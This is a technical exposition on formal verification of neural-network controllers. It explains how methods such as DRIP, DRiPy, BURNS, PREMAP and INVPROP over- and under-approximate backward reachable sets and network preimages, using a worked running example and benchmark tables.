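The backreachable set is often so large that the bounds over it are loose. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) tightens them iteratively. It computes a superset of the states that lead to the target, bounds the loop again over that superset alone, uses the tighter bounds to compute a new superset, and repeats. This is sound because the bounds only have to hold at the states that lead to the target, and the previous superset contains all of them.

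On the running example's cell [−0.25, 1], the first round gives [1/6, 1]. The neuron is active everywhere in this smaller interval, so both bounds equal 1 − x, and the second round gives [1/2, 1], the exact set.

Refinement does not always shrink the superset. The theorem in *DRIP* guarantees that each superset lies inside the one before, but the two may be equal. Starting from [−1, 1], the chord is (x + 1)/2 and the lower bound on x' is 0. The upper bound is never negative, whatever slope the lower line has, so every state in [−1, 1] stays in the superset and further rounds change nothing. Here, only a split can remove states from the superset. Everett and colleagues note that refinement and splitting can be combined.

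DRIP also replaces boxes with polytopes, which are convex sets with flat faces that can point in any direction. Suppose the inequalities Hx' ≤ h describe the target. CROWN finds a matrix M and a vector n such that Mx + n ≤ Hx' for every x in the current superset. A state that leads to the target must then satisfy Mx + n ≤ h, so each face of the target gives one face of the new superset, with no linear program to solve. In the running example, the face x' ≤ 0.5 and the bound x' ≥ 0.6 − 0.6x combine to 0.6 − 0.6x ≤ 0.5, which gives the limit x ≥ 1/6 found earlier.

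The algorithm bounds the network over a polytope, rather than over a box around it, by listing the polytope's corners and writing each state as a weighted average of them. Listing corners takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables, so a variant of the algorithm uses boxes for this stage. On the systems from the earlier linear-programming papers, Everett and colleagues report bounds up to 371 times tighter, computed in about 0.3 seconds.

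### Outer sets for nonlinear plants

DRIP assumes a linear plant. The FABRIC paper (Akinwande et al.) extends the idea to nonlinear plants with an algorithm called DRiPy, which starts with D as its domain. In each round, it encloses the plant's dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds over the current domain and adds a mixed-integer encoding of the network. It then finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable among the states that may reach the target. These values define a box, which becomes the domain for the next round and allows tighter bounds on the dynamics. The algorithm stops when a round reduces the box's volume by less than about 1 percent, or after ten rounds.

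Mixed-integer programs can take a long time to solve, so the experiments limit each solver call to 900 seconds. When minimizing a variable, the solver also maintains a proven lower bound on the minimum, and the algorithm uses this bound instead of the best solution found so far. An interrupted call therefore produces a larger box, but the over-approximation remains sound.

Akinwande and colleagues compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, the version of Rober and colleagues' method for nonlinear plants. They used three systems from a verification competition: TORA (a cart with four state variables), a unicycle model of a car (also four), and an aircraft attitude model (six). For each system, they trained a small, a medium and a large network to imitate a conventional controller. Each method traced the unsafe set back five steps, encoding all five in the same program. The table gives the results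 for the medium networks. The last column gives each volume divided by the volume of D.

| System | Method | Time (s) | Volume | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | HyBReach-MILP | 1.1 | 0.139 | 0.004% |
| TORA | DRiPy, no refinement | 2.6 | 0.157 | 0.004% |
| TORA | DRiPy | 5.2 | 0.041 | 0.001% |
| Unicycle | HyBReach-MILP | 4,981 | 1,700 | 23% |
| Unicycle | DRiPy, no refinement | 55 | 151 | 2.1% |
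| Unicycle | DRiPy | 125 | 42 | 0.6% |
| Attitude | HyBReach-MILP | 1,903 | 373,000 | 63% |
| Attitude | DRiPy, no refinement | 91 | 25,700 | 4.3% |
| Attitude | DRiPy | 1,060 | 125 | 0.02% |

On TORA all the sets are tiny, and HyBReach-MILP is the fastest method. On the attitude model its superset fills almost two thirds of the domain D, so it cannot be used to certify any starting set in that part of D. DRiPy's set is nearly 3,000 times smaller. Most of this gain comes from refinement, which shrinks the set about 200-fold but takes more than ten times as long as a single round. The unicycle time of 125 seconds is unusually short because refinement converged early. With the small and large networks it took 1,898 and 1,611 seconds, still well below the times for HyBReach-MILP.

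The time limit accounts for part of the difference. HyBReach-MILP often reached it and had to return the looser bounds it had proven by then. On the attitude model it also used a coarser enclosure of the dynamics, because it timed out with the setting used elsewhere. The comparison therefore shows what each method achieves in a fixed time, and HyBReach-MILP might return much smaller sets if it had more. The number of remaining false alarms can't be determined from the volumes, because Akinwande and colleagues compare the supersets only with one another, not with an estimate of the true set.

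## Under-approximation: proving that a goal is reached

To prove that a loop reaches a goal set T, an analyst computes a subset of the states that must lead to T and checks that it contains every possible starting state. Let S again be the set of starting states. Let mustₜ(T) contain the states from which every sequence of disturbances puts the loop in T exactly t steps later, and let Iₜ be a subset of mustₜ(T). The reaching certificate for step t is the condition

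S ⊆ Iₜ.

If S ⊆ Iₜ, every trajectory from S is in T at step t. This follows because Iₜ is contained in mustₜ(T), the set of states from which the loop is certain to be in T exactly t steps later.

A superset cannot replace Iₜ because it can contain states that miss the goal, as [−1, 1] does in the running example.

Suppose the goal is [0, 0.5] and the loop starts somewhere in [0.6, 0.8]. The interval [0.5, 0.9] lies inside the one-step must-reach set and contains all the starting states, so the loop is in the goal after one step. It may then leave the goal. From 0.75, for example, the loop goes to 0.25, then back to 0.75, and keeps alternating, so it is in the goal only at odd steps.

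An avoidance proof has to cover every step, but a proof that a goal is reached only has to show that the loop enters it once. Akinwande and colleagues require a single step t at which the backward set contains all of S. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *BURNS*, only require S to lie in the union of the subsets for steps 1 to k, so different starting states may arrive at different times. For the starting set [−0.8, −0.2], only this weaker condition can be met. States up to −0.5 arrive after one step and the others after two (−0.2 goes to 0.8 and then to 0.2), but there is no single step at which the loop is in the goal from every starting state.

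Even the union of the must-reach sets can leave out states from which the loop always reaches the goal. If some disturbances bring the loop to the goal at step 1 and the rest at step 2, the starting state may belong to neither step's must-reach set.

### Reading an enclosure with "every successor"

The enclosure E(x) from the previous section, which gives each state a range containing all its true successors, also yields a subset. Instead of the states for which some value in the range lies in the target, collect those for which every value does:

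I = {x in D : E(x) ⊆ T}.

E(x) contains every true successor of x, so if E(x) lies inside T, all of those successors do too, and x belongs to the must-reach set. A loose enclosure can leave must-reach states out of I, but it cannot add states outside the must-reach set.

On the cell [−0.25, 1], the linear bounds gave

0.6 − 0.6x ≤ x' ≤ 1 − 0.6x.

This range lies inside [0, 0.5] if its lower end is at least 0 and its upper end is at most 0.5. The first condition holds for x ≤ 1 and the second for x ≥ 5/6, so the subset is [5/6, 1]. The exact set on this cell is [1/2, 1]. At 0.9 the range runs from 0.06 to 0.46, which is inside [0, 0.5]. At 0.7 it runs from 0.18 to 0.58, which extends past 0.5, so the subset excludes 0.7 even though its true successor, 0.3, is in the goal.

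The superset from the same bounds was [1/6, 1]. One relaxation therefore divides the cell into three parts: states below 1/6 certainly miss the target, states from 5/6 upward certainly reach it, and states in between are undecided by the bounds. The undecided part is 2/3 long because the range is 0.4 wide and both its ends fall by 0.6 for each unit increase in x.

Several operations that are safe for supersets must be reversed for subsets. An analyst can replace a superset with a box that encloses it, but a box that replaces a subset must fit inside it. Two supersets of the same set can be combined by taking their intersection, and two subsets by taking their union.

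### The closed form for linear plants

For a linear plant, x' = Ax + Bu + c, the "every successor" condition reduces to a list of linear inequalities, which Everett and colleagues derived in 2021 for a box-shaped goal and a noise-free loop. Their method first computes a box R around the backreachable set, then linear bounds πL(x) ≤ π(x) ≤ πU(x) on the network over R. BReach-LP, which came a year later, starts with the same two stages.

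Consider one face of the goal, the upper limit on the state variable numbered k. The next value of this variable is

x'ₖ = (Ax)ₖ + Bₖ₁u₁ + Bₖ₂u₂ + ... + cₖ,

and it has to stay below the limit for every control between the two bounds. The worst control is the one that makes the sum largest. It sets uⱼ to its upper bound if Bₖⱼ is positive and to its lower bound if Bₖⱼ is negative. If the limit holds for this control, it holds for all the others. For a lower limit, the worst control makes the sum smallest, so the choices swap.

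Because πL and πU are linear in x, so is the worst control for each face. Substituting it for u leaves a linear inequality in x alone. With n state variables, the goal contributes 2n inequalities, and another 2n keep x inside R, where the network bounds are valid. These 4n inequalities define a polytope whose states all lead to the goal. Unlike BReach-LP, the method needs no solver for its final stage.

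In the running example B = 1, and on the cell [−0.25, 1] the network bounds are

0.6 − 1.6x ≤ u ≤ 1 − 1.6x.

For the face x' ≤ 0.5, the worst control is the upper bound, which gives x + 1 − 1.6x ≤ 0.5, or x ≥ 5/6. For the face x' ≥ 0, the worst control is the lower bound, which gives x + 0.6 − 1.6x ≥ 0, or x ≤ 1. Together these give [5/6, 1] again.

The substitution works face by face because the condition must hold for every control. If every control satisfies the first limit and every control satisfies the second, then every control satisfies both. The same reasoning fails when the condition need only hold for some control, since one control might satisfy the first limit and a different one the second. Rober and colleagues explain that the closed form depends on the "for all" condition, so they needed another approach for supersets.

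Everett and colleagues tested the closed form on a double integrator, a point mass with position and velocity as its state and acceleration as its control. The network had two hidden layers of five neurons each, and the goal was a position between 2.5 and 3 with a velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. They divided the goal into grids from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 cells and computed a one-step subset for each cell. On the coarsest grid, some subsets were empty, which left clear gaps in the union. Finer grids covered much more of the goal. They also sampled states from the subsets and simulated one step, and all of them landed in the goal.

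### When the subset is empty

Loose bounds can easily make the subset empty. Over the whole domain D, the chord puts the lower end of the range at −1 for every state, so the subset is empty whatever the slope of the lower line. An empty subset is sound, but it cannot certify that any state reaches the goal.

A state can be in the subset only if its range is no wider than the goal. On the cell [−0.25, 1], the range is 0.4 wide, only slightly less than the goal's width of 0.5. If the goal shrinks to [0, 0.3], the subset is empty, although every state in [0.7, 1] still reaches the goal. The superset for this smaller goal is [0.5, 1], which still rules out more than half of the cell.

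A disturbance of at most 0.1 also widens each range by 0.1 on both sides, to a width of 0.6, so it no longer fits into [0, 0.5]. The computed subset is then empty, while the true must-reach set on the cell is [0.6, 0.9].

Splitting the region of states also helps. Cutting [−1, 1] at −0.25 gives the subsets [−1, −0.5] and [5/6, 1], which make up two thirds of the exact preimage. A second cut at 0.25 recovers all of it. The neuron is active throughout [0.25, 1], so the bounds there are exact. The bounds are loose only on [−0.25, 0.25], which contains none of the preimage because its successors all lie above the goal.

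Domain refinement, as in DRIP, can have the same effect as a cut. Bounding the loop again over [1/6, 1], the superset for the original cell, gives the exact subset [1/2, 1].

Splitting the goal is riskier, because a state is lost if its range straddles a cut, even when the whole range lies in the goal. If the goal is split into [0, 0.25] and [0.25, 0.5], for example, a range 0.4 wide fits in neither part, so with unchanged bounds the subset [5/6, 1] is lost. Finer grids helped in the double-integrator test because a smaller part of the goal has a smaller backreachable set, and CROWN's bounds are tighter over a smaller set. Splitting the goal helps only if the tighter bounds add more states than the cuts remove.

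### Testing a start set against a union of boxes

When the subset is convex and the starting set S is a box, the inclusion test only needs to check the box's corners, because a convex set that contains them contains the whole box. Methods that split the region or build the subset around sampled states return a union, which may not be convex, so checking the corners is not enough. For example, both ends of [−0.6, 0.9] lie in [−1, −0.5] ∪ [5/6, 1], but the loop misses the goal from 0. Requiring a single member of the union to contain all of S would be sound but too strict, because several members can cover S together when none does alone, as [0.5, 0.8] and [0.7, 1] do for [0.6, 0.9].

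Sidrane and Tumova test whether the boxes cover S by searching for a counterexample, a state in S that lies outside every box. A state is outside a box if it lies beyond at least one of the box's faces, and a mixed-integer program can express this condition with one binary variable per face. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the boxes cover S and the certificate holds.

A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so m boxes for each of k steps require 2n·k·m binary variables. Sidrane and Tumova's test case was a robot moving in a plane, with a network of three ten-neuron layers choosing its heading. With 15 boxes for each of seven steps, the formula gives 420 binary variables. Computing the boxes took 8.5 minutes, but checking a starting set against them took less than a tenth of a second, so an engineer can compute the boxes once and then check many starting sets quickly.

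The encoding treats a state on a box's boundary as outside the box, because solvers accept inequalities such as x ≥ b but not strict ones. The test can therefore fail even when the boxes cover the starting set. If the boxes are [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 1] and the starting set is [0.6, 0.9], the solver returns 0.75 as a counterexample, although both boxes contain it. Boxes around sampled states often overlap, so the problem may not arise. Grid cells meet exactly at their faces, so an analyst who uses this test on them should make neighbouring cells overlap slightly.

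### Whole start sets and single observed states

The reaching certificate covers a whole starting set, so it suits a proof completed before deployment. It fails if even one starting state lies outside the subset. If engineers can choose the starting set, they can avoid this failure by choosing it from inside the subset. Everett and colleagues present their backward method as a way to do this when only the target is known.

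A subset can also certify one observed state, even if it covers only part of S. Everett and colleagues suggest checking that the system's starting state lies in one of the computed polytopes before starting the system. A computer substitutes the measured state into each polytope's inequalities and checks whether at least one polytope has all its inequalities satisfied. Suppose the running example can start anywhere in [0.7, 1]. The subset [5/6, 1] does not certify this whole set, but it does certify a run that starts at 0.9.

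Without disturbances, running the model forward from a single state is a simpler way to check whether it reaches the goal. The membership test is more useful with disturbances, because membership in a must-reach subset covers every sequence of disturbances, while a simulation follows only one. The stored subset also shows where to move the machine if its present state is not certified.

The membership test needs an accurate measurement as well as an accurate model. With sensor noise, the measured state may lie inside the subset while the true state lies outside it. The network would also compute its control from the wrong state, so the model has to include the sensor error as a disturbance.

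### What a failed test means

If S does not lie inside the subset, the test does not show whether the loop reaches the goal. With the subset [5/6, 1], the test fails for both starting sets [0.6, 0.9] and [0.4, 0.9]. The loop reaches the goal from every state in [0.6, 0.9], but in [0.4, 0.9] it misses the goal from 0.4, which goes to 0.6.

In the robot experiment, Sidrane and Tumova checked two starting sets with 5, 15 and 25 boxes per step. The first set failed with 5 boxes and passed with 15 and 25. The robot and its network were the same each time, so the check with 5 boxes failed only because the computed subset was too small. By a sampling estimate, the union of the subsets over all seven steps covered 59 percent of the true set with 5 boxes and 88 percent with 15. The second set failed all three times, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the robot reaches the goal from there.

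The solver's counterexample can help settle such a case, because it is a starting state outside all the boxes from which an analyst can simulate the loop. If the trajectory reaches the goal, the subset was too small near that state, and adding a box around it or tightening the bounds there may complete the certificate. If the loop is undisturbed and the trajectory misses the goal at every step up to k, no subset can certify S for that horizon.

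## Under-approximating the preimage of a network alone

An analyst can also study the network alone, outside the control loop, and look for inputs that are guaranteed to give an output in a chosen set O. O might represent the action "push left" for a controller or the label "stop sign" for an image classifier. The certified inputs form a subset of the network's preimage of O.

In the running example, the network is the controller u = 1 − 2·ReLU(x) on D = [−2, 2]. If O is the set of controls u ≤ 0, which never push the state to the right, the exact preimage is [0.5, 2].

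### A polytope of certified inputs

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, start from an output set O described by linear constraints. For example, a classifier chooses label 1 when y₁ − yᵢ ≥ 0 for every other output yᵢ. They add a linear layer to the end of the network to compute the left-hand side of each constraint, which turns the constraint into a condition gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 on the input x. CROWN then computes a linear lower bound on each gᵢ that holds throughout a box of inputs. The inputs in the box where all the lower bounds are at least 0 form a polytope. Every gᵢ is also at least 0 there, so every input in the polytope gives an output in O.

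The running example has one constraint, g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 1 ≥ 0. Bounding ReLU(x) below by the line αx gives g(x) ≥ 2αx − 1. This bound certifies nothing with α = 0, [1, 2] with α = 1/2, and the whole preimage, [0.5, 2], with α = 1.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the algorithm can choose the slopes that make the polytope largest. Robustness verifiers tune the same slopes to raise the bound's worst value over the region instead. Volume is harder to optimize, because computing it exactly is slow and provides no gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate it by drawing random points in the box and counting those that satisfy all the constraints, meaning that the smallest of the point's lower bounds is at least 0. They then replace this test with a smooth function of the smallest bound and adjust the slopes by gradient steps. Because the final slopes are valid whatever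 the sample, a poor sample can make the polytope small but can't make it wrong.

### Splitting the inputs or a neuron

Tuning cannot tighten every loose bound. Suppose O contains the controls u ≥ 0 instead, so that the preimage is [−2, 0.5] and the constraint is 1 − 2·ReLU(x) ≥ 0. A lower bound on this function needs an upper bound on the neuron, and the only upper line is the chord x/2 + 1, which has no adjustable slope. The resulting bound certifies only [−2, −1]. Splitting D at 0 makes the neuron linear on each half, and the bounds on the two halves then certify [−2, 0] and [0, 0.5], which together make up the whole preimage.

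Halving a box along each of its d inputs gives 2^d smaller boxes, so in higher dimensions the algorithm must choose which box to split and along which input. It keeps its boxes in a queue and takes the one with the largest estimated gap between the volume of the preimage and that of the polytope. It then tries a cut along each input and keeps the cut that gives the largest total polytope volume. In early rounds every candidate polytope may be empty, so it cannot compare the cuts by volume. PREMAP, Zhang and colleagues' successor to the 2023 method, solves this by also scoring how close the sampled points come to satisfying the constraints. This reduced the number of polytopes in the subset by 44 percent and the computation time by 51 percent, averaged over the controllers they tested.

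Cutting along inputs is impractical for images, which have hundreds of inputs. The alternative is to split an unstable neuron, one that is inactive in part of the region and active in the rest. The split separates these two parts, so the neuron's bounds become exact on both. The 2023 method chooses the neuron that divides the sampled points most evenly.

If earlier neurons are still unstable, the boundary between a neuron's active and inactive sides is not flat, so a polytope must replace it with a flat face. A sound choice is to keep the inputs where a linear lower bound proves the neuron active and those where a linear upper bound proves it inactive, leaving out the strip between them. The PREMAP paper also allows a single plane anywhere between the two bounds. That is safe when the plane is the exact boundary, as it is for a first-layer neuron. Otherwise, an input can fall on the wrong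 side of the plane, where the output bounds were computed for the neuron's other state.

PREMAP also uses each split to improve the bounds on the output. Where the neuron's input z is negative, it adds a term βz, with β ≥ 0, to the lower bound. This term can only lower the bound there, so the bound stays valid. Tuning β changes the bound's slope so that the bound certifies more inputs.

Each region contributes one polytope, and the polytopes do not overlap. Their union lies inside the preimage after every round, so the user can stop the algorithm at any time. Zhang and colleagues prove that splitting a region never shrinks the union, but they note that this guarantee fails when the algorithm also tunes the slopes, because gradient steps on a sampled estimate of the volume can make a polytope smaller. A program could restore the guarantee by restricting the old polytope to each new region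 and keeping it alongside the new one, since both lie inside the preimage.

### The superset from the upper bounds

Replacing each lower bound with an upper bound gives a superset of the preimage. If gᵢ(x) ≥ 0, its upper bound is also at least 0, so every input in the preimage is kept. The algorithm now tunes the slopes to make the volume small, and the union of the polytopes over all regions contains the preimage. For u ≤ 0 in the running example, the chord gives g(x) ≤ x + 1 and the superset [−1, 2].

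The PREMAP paper illustrates both sets with a network that assigns each point of the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] to one of four parking lots. Lot 1 is the quarter where both coordinates are at most 1. Over the whole square, the bounds on y₁ − y₂ are

lower: −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98,

upper: −12.23x₁ − x₂ + 15.18.

Along the bottom edge, where x₂ = 0, the lower bound is positive only up to x₁ = 0.72, and the upper bound rules out label 1 only beyond x₁ = 1.24. Between these values, the bounds don't determine the network's label until the algorithm tunes them or splits the input region.

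### Tests on small controllers and images

The experiments measure coverage, the volume of the computed set divided by the volume of the true preimage. Coverage is below 100 percent for a subset and above it for a superset. In the running example, the true preimage is [0.5, 2], so the subset [1, 2] has coverage of 67 percent and the superset [−1, 2] has coverage of 200 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on the parking network and on nine networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision (VCAS). They also tested it on three controllers: Cartpole, which balances a pole on a cart; Lunarlander, which lands a spacecraft; and Dubinsrejoin, which steers an aircraft back to its leader. The algorithm split the inputs and stopped at 90 or 110 percent coverage for the parking and VCAS networks and at 75 or 125 percent for the controllers. The table gives averages for parking and VCAS, and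 the widest input region for each controller.

| Task | Hidden neurons | Exact preimage | Subset | Superset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 20 | 13 polytopes, 3,175 s | 4 polytopes, 94.5%, 1.1 s | 4 polytopes, 108.1%, 1.1 s |
| VCAS | 21 | 131 polytopes, 6,363 s | 15 polytopes, 90.8%, 10.8 s | 1 polytope, 104.1%, 1.0 s |
| Cartpole | 128 | not feasible | 66 polytopes, 75.5%, 31 s | 22 polytopes, 124.6%, 11 s |
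| Lunarlander | 128 | not feasible | 97 polytopes, 75.1%, 76 s | 90 polytopes, 124.9%, 72 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 512 | not feasible | 677 polytopes, 75.0%, 590 s | 43 polytopes, 124.4%, 42 s |

The exact column comes from a piece-by-piece enumeration method that Matoba and Fleuret published in 2020. Exact enumeration probably needs less time on networks this small than the column shows. The parking network has two inputs and one layer of 20 neurons, which divide the input plane along 20 lines into at most 211 pieces, and 53 minutes is a long time to enumerate so few. The number of pieces is a real obstacle for the larger controllers, and Zhang and colleagues report that the exact method could not handle them.

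Subsets usually needed more polytopes than supersets. A region's edges help confine a superset, but a subset has to lie inside both the region and the preimage, which often takes finer cuts.

For images, the task was to find which altered versions of a handwritten digit a network of six 100-neuron layers still classifies correctly. Each of the 784 pixels could change by up to a given amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. With neuron splitting but without the β terms, 522 polytopes covered 75 percent of the preimage for changes of up to 0.08, in about five minutes. For changes of up to 0.09, the same algorithm covered only 16.5 percent. Adding the β terms raised that to 75 percent, with 563 polytopes in six minutes. The β terms made almost no difference for supersets, where tuning left them close to zero.

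Small patches with arbitrary pixel values were harder. The algorithm certified every sampled 3 × 3 patch in the centre of the image, but for 4 × 4 patches the subset covered only 43 percent of the preimage, even with the β terms. Central pixels probably influence more neurons, and so leave more of them unstable.

### What PREMAP2 improves

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a faster version of PREMAP that also handles convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Its largest gain comes from how it chooses which neuron to split. How evenly a split divides the samples is a poor guide to how much it will tighten the bounds, so PREMAP2 mainly scores neurons by how much error their relaxation adds to the output.

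PREMAP2 also skips the slow bound computation for a region whose samples show that it would contribute little. When it splits a neuron, it uses the new constraint to tighten the ranges of earlier neurons and of the inputs. In tests that switched the changes off one at a time, skipping regions helped considerably, while tightening the ranges had only a minor effect because it took extra time.

The original algorithm draws its sample points once, so every split leaves fewer in each region. PREMAP2 draws new points when too few remain. It starts from a point inside the region, picks a random direction, moves to a random position along that line within the region, and repeats.

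Björklund and colleagues compared PREMAP and PREMAP2 on traffic sign images in which a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels could take any values. They allowed ten minutes per image and required 90 percent coverage. PREMAP finished 50 percent of the subsets for a fully connected network and 36 percent for a convolutional one, while PREMAP2 finished 85 and 70 percent.

With both versions restricted to splitting neurons, PREMAP2 reached 75 percent coverage on Lunarlander in 30 seconds, while PREMAP was still at 49 percent after ten minutes. Neuron splitting works poorly for PREMAP on problems with few inputs. On Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP2 covered only 47 percent in ten minutes, whereas the original PREMAP had reached 75 percent on the same region in about three minutes by splitting inputs instead. For small controllers, the choice between splitting neurons and splitting inputs can therefore matter more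 than the version of the algorithm.

### Interpolants and INVPROP

Inverse abstraction, which Dathathri, Gao and Murray introduced in 2019, uses interpolants to simplify the description of a preimage. An interpolant of two contradictory logical formulas is a formula that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that occur in both. It can replace a complicated exact description of a layer with a simpler one. This avoids exact enumeration, but Zhang and colleagues point out that computing interpolants takes time exponential in the number of hidden neurons, so the method also scales poorly.

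*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, which computes supersets of the preimage. For a chosen direction c, INVPROP finds a lower bound m on c·x over all inputs whose output lies in O. Every input in the preimage then satisfies c·x ≥ m, and the bounds for several directions together enclose the preimage in a polytope. To find m without a linear-programming solver, INVPROP adds the output constraint to the objective with a non-negative weight. Any such weight gives a valid bound, and INVPROP adjusts the weight by gradient steps to tighten the bound.

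The method's main advantage is that it also uses the output constraint to narrow the ranges of hidden neurons. These ranges need to hold only for inputs that lead to O, as in DRIP's domain refinement.

In the running example with u ≤ 0, the first round uses the chord over [−2, 2] and gives x ≥ −1. The neuron's input is x, so the input range shrinks to [−1, 2]. The new chord, 2(x + 1)/3, gives x ≥ −0.25, and the third round gives x ≥ 0.3125. The neuron is now active over the whole remaining range, so the fourth round gives the exact boundary, x ≥ 0.5, without any splitting.

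In a network with several layers, a better range in one layer can improve the ranges in all the others, so INVPROP goes through the layers repeatedly. On Rober and colleagues' double-integrator benchmark, Kotha and colleagues report supersets more than 2,500 times tighter than before, computed 2.5 times faster. The method still has to split the inputs when the preimage has separate pieces.

The same shortcut does not work for subsets, because a certificate has to rule out inputs that give wrong outputs, and ranges that hold only for inputs with the right output cannot be used to do that. An analyst can instead use INVPROP to enclose the inputs that violate each output constraint, then take everything outside these enclosures. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with PREMAP. On the parking task, it gave 91 percent coverage in 2.4 seconds, against 94.5 percent in 1.1 seconds for PREMAP.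 On Dubinsrejoin, it stopped at 44 percent after six minutes, while PREMAP reached 76.5 percent in 13 seconds.

The comparison is less one-sided for supersets. On Cartpole, INVPROP's superset had 112 percent coverage and PREMAP's had 124 percent, but INVPROP took 225 seconds and PREMAP took six. INVPROP also updates every layer from every other, so its computation grows with the square of the network's depth. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining INVPROP's range tightening with PREMAP's choice of splits.

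### Claims about inputs and claims about shares

Kotha and colleagues analysed a classifier with an extra output for unfamiliar data. They computed a superset of the inputs that the classifier accepts as familiar, so they could certify that it rejects every input outside that superset. Björklund and colleagues also computed a subset, which let them certify that the classifier accepts every input in the subset.

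If a subset of the preimage fills at least a share p of an input region's volume, the network maps at least that share of the region into O. In the running example, the untuned subset [1, 2] proves that u ≤ 0 on at least 25 percent of D. The superset [−1, 2] gives an upper limit of 75 percent, and the true share is 37.5 percent. A superset can't prove a lower limit, because its volume may come from inputs with outputs outside O.

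Zhang and colleagues proved in this way that the parking network correctly labels at least 95 percent of the points in lot 1. The algorithm took under a second to find two polytopes whose exact combined share of the lot is 95.2 percent. For a collision-avoidance network, they considered encounters in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically, so the correct advice is "clear of conflict". Using six polytopes, they proved that the network gives this advice in at least 90 percent of the region.

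These proofs need exact volumes. The 2023 algorithm uses samples to decide when the subset is probably large enough, then computes the exact volume of each polytope before it answers "true". The polytopes do not overlap, so their volumes can be added. The corresponding algorithm in the PREMAP paper compares only an estimated volume with the threshold, although its soundness proof assumes the exact one. As written, the algorithm therefore estimates the share but does not prove that it meets the threshold.

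Coverage is always an estimate in these experiments, because its denominator is the volume of the unknown preimage. A claim that a subset covers 95 percent of the preimage comes from counting sample points, whereas a claim that at least 95 percent of a region gets label 1 can be proved. The subset is contained in the preimage even if the coverage estimate is wrong.

In one image experiment, with changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, a leading verifier ran for 267 seconds without deciding whether the network classified every altered image correctly. The 2023 method took three seconds to return two polytopes that contained all the sampled images. With the 10,000 samples that Zhang and colleagues normally used, this result would give 95 percent confidence that the polytopes miss less than about 0.03 percent of the region. It would not rule out a misclassified image, so whether the network classifies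 every altered image correctly remains undecided.

PREMAP2 adds confidence intervals to its volume estimates by redrawing from the existing samples many times and recalculating the volumes. With 2,000 samples, the intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks. But if every sample lies in the subset, every redraw also gives 100 percent, so the interval has zero width and doesn't indicate how much the samples might have missed.

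A share of volume equals a probability only if all inputs are equally likely. For other distributions, PREMAP2 lets the user weight the samples. Björklund and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a person has a high income, using a model of the population to set the weights. They estimated that the network predicts a high income for at most 53 percent of women and at least 67 percent of men. Weighting reduced the effective sample size to 4 to 7 percent of the number of samples drawn, so these bounds are less certain than those for a uniform distribution.

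### Why the preimage does not settle a control loop

The next state depends on the current state as well as the control, so knowing which states make a controller push left does not determine where the system goes next. In the running example, the controller outputs u = 1 at both −0.75 and 0. The plant moves from −0.75 to 0.25, inside the target [0, 0.5], but from 0 it moves to 1, outside the target. The loop's backward reachable set therefore contains −0.75 but not 0. Because both states produce the same control, the preimage of any control set O contains both or neither, so it cannot equal the backward reachable set.

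For a linear plant, the analyst can solve this by making the plant part of the network. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the closed-loop map of the running example is

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

a network with two hidden neurons. Its preimage of [0, 0.5] is the backward reachable set for one step. Kotha and colleagues treat the double integrator similarly, with a function that takes the present position and velocity to the next ones and contains the controller. If the plant is nonlinear, the bounds must enclose it too.

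Reaching a goal usually takes several steps, and the result of one step becomes the target of the next. PREMAP accepts a single polyhedron as its output set but returns a union of polytopes, so an analyst would have to trace each polytope back separately. A subset with 677 polytopes, as in the Dubinsrejoin test, would create 677 problems, and each could return hundreds more polytopes. Solving them separately would also lose states whose range extends across two polytopes, just as splitting a goal does.

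## Under-approximating the backward reachable set of a whole loop

Methods for a whole loop avoid most of this growth by bounding the plant and the network together and looking for a simple set of states, often a box, that reach the goal several steps later. The closed form from 2021 does this for one step of a linear plant. Sidrane and Tumova's BURNS algorithm was the first to handle nonlinear plants.

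### BURNS: a ball that stops at the nearest miss

BURNS builds its subset out of balls. Each ball for step t takes four stages.

1. Draw states from the domain D and simulate each for t steps until one ends in the goal. This state is the seed.
2. Enclose the plant between piecewise-linear bounds, and write t copies of the plant and the network as one mixed-integer program.
3. Find the state closest to the seed from which at least one trajectory within the bounds ends outside the goal or on its edge.
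4. Keep the ball around the seed whose radius is the distance to that state.

If a state is closer to the seed than this nearest miss, every trajectory the bounds allow from it ends in the goal, including the true one. The same holds for states on the ball's surface, because the goal includes its edge. In terms of the complement identity, BURNS finds part of must(T) by staying outside may(Tᶜ).

In the running example without a disturbance, suppose the goal is [0, 0.5] and the seed is 0.7, which goes to 0.3. The nearest state to the left of the seed that does not land strictly inside the goal is 0.5, at a distance of 0.2. The nearest to the right is 1, at a distance of 0.3. The smaller distance sets the radius, so the ball is [0.5, 0.9] and leaves out the states between 0.9 and 1, which also reach the goal. A seed at 0.75 would have given all of [0.5, 1]. Covering the other half of the preimage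 requires a separate seed.

The plant in this example is linear and the mixed-integer encoding of the network is exact, so the ball extends as far as the true set allows. Bounding a nonlinear plant adds slack. For a seed at 0.7, the earlier bounds 0.6 − 0.6x ≤ x' ≤ 1 − 0.6x on the cell [−0.25, 1] allow successors up to 0.58, so the seed itself is a possible miss and the ball has radius zero, even though the simulation reached the goal. For a seed at 0.9, the nearest possible miss is 5/6, so the ball runs from 5/6 to about 0.97.

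The shape of the ball depends on how the program measures distance. The ball is a box with equal sides if the distance is the largest difference in any one state variable, and a diamond if it is the sum of the differences. Both distances keep the program linear. Ordinary Euclidean distance turns it into a mixed-integer convex program, which is harder to solve, though a solver can still find its global optimum. Because the box has equal sides, the variable with the least room limits all the others. Rescaling the variables before the search would ease this, for instance when some are positions in metres and others are angles.

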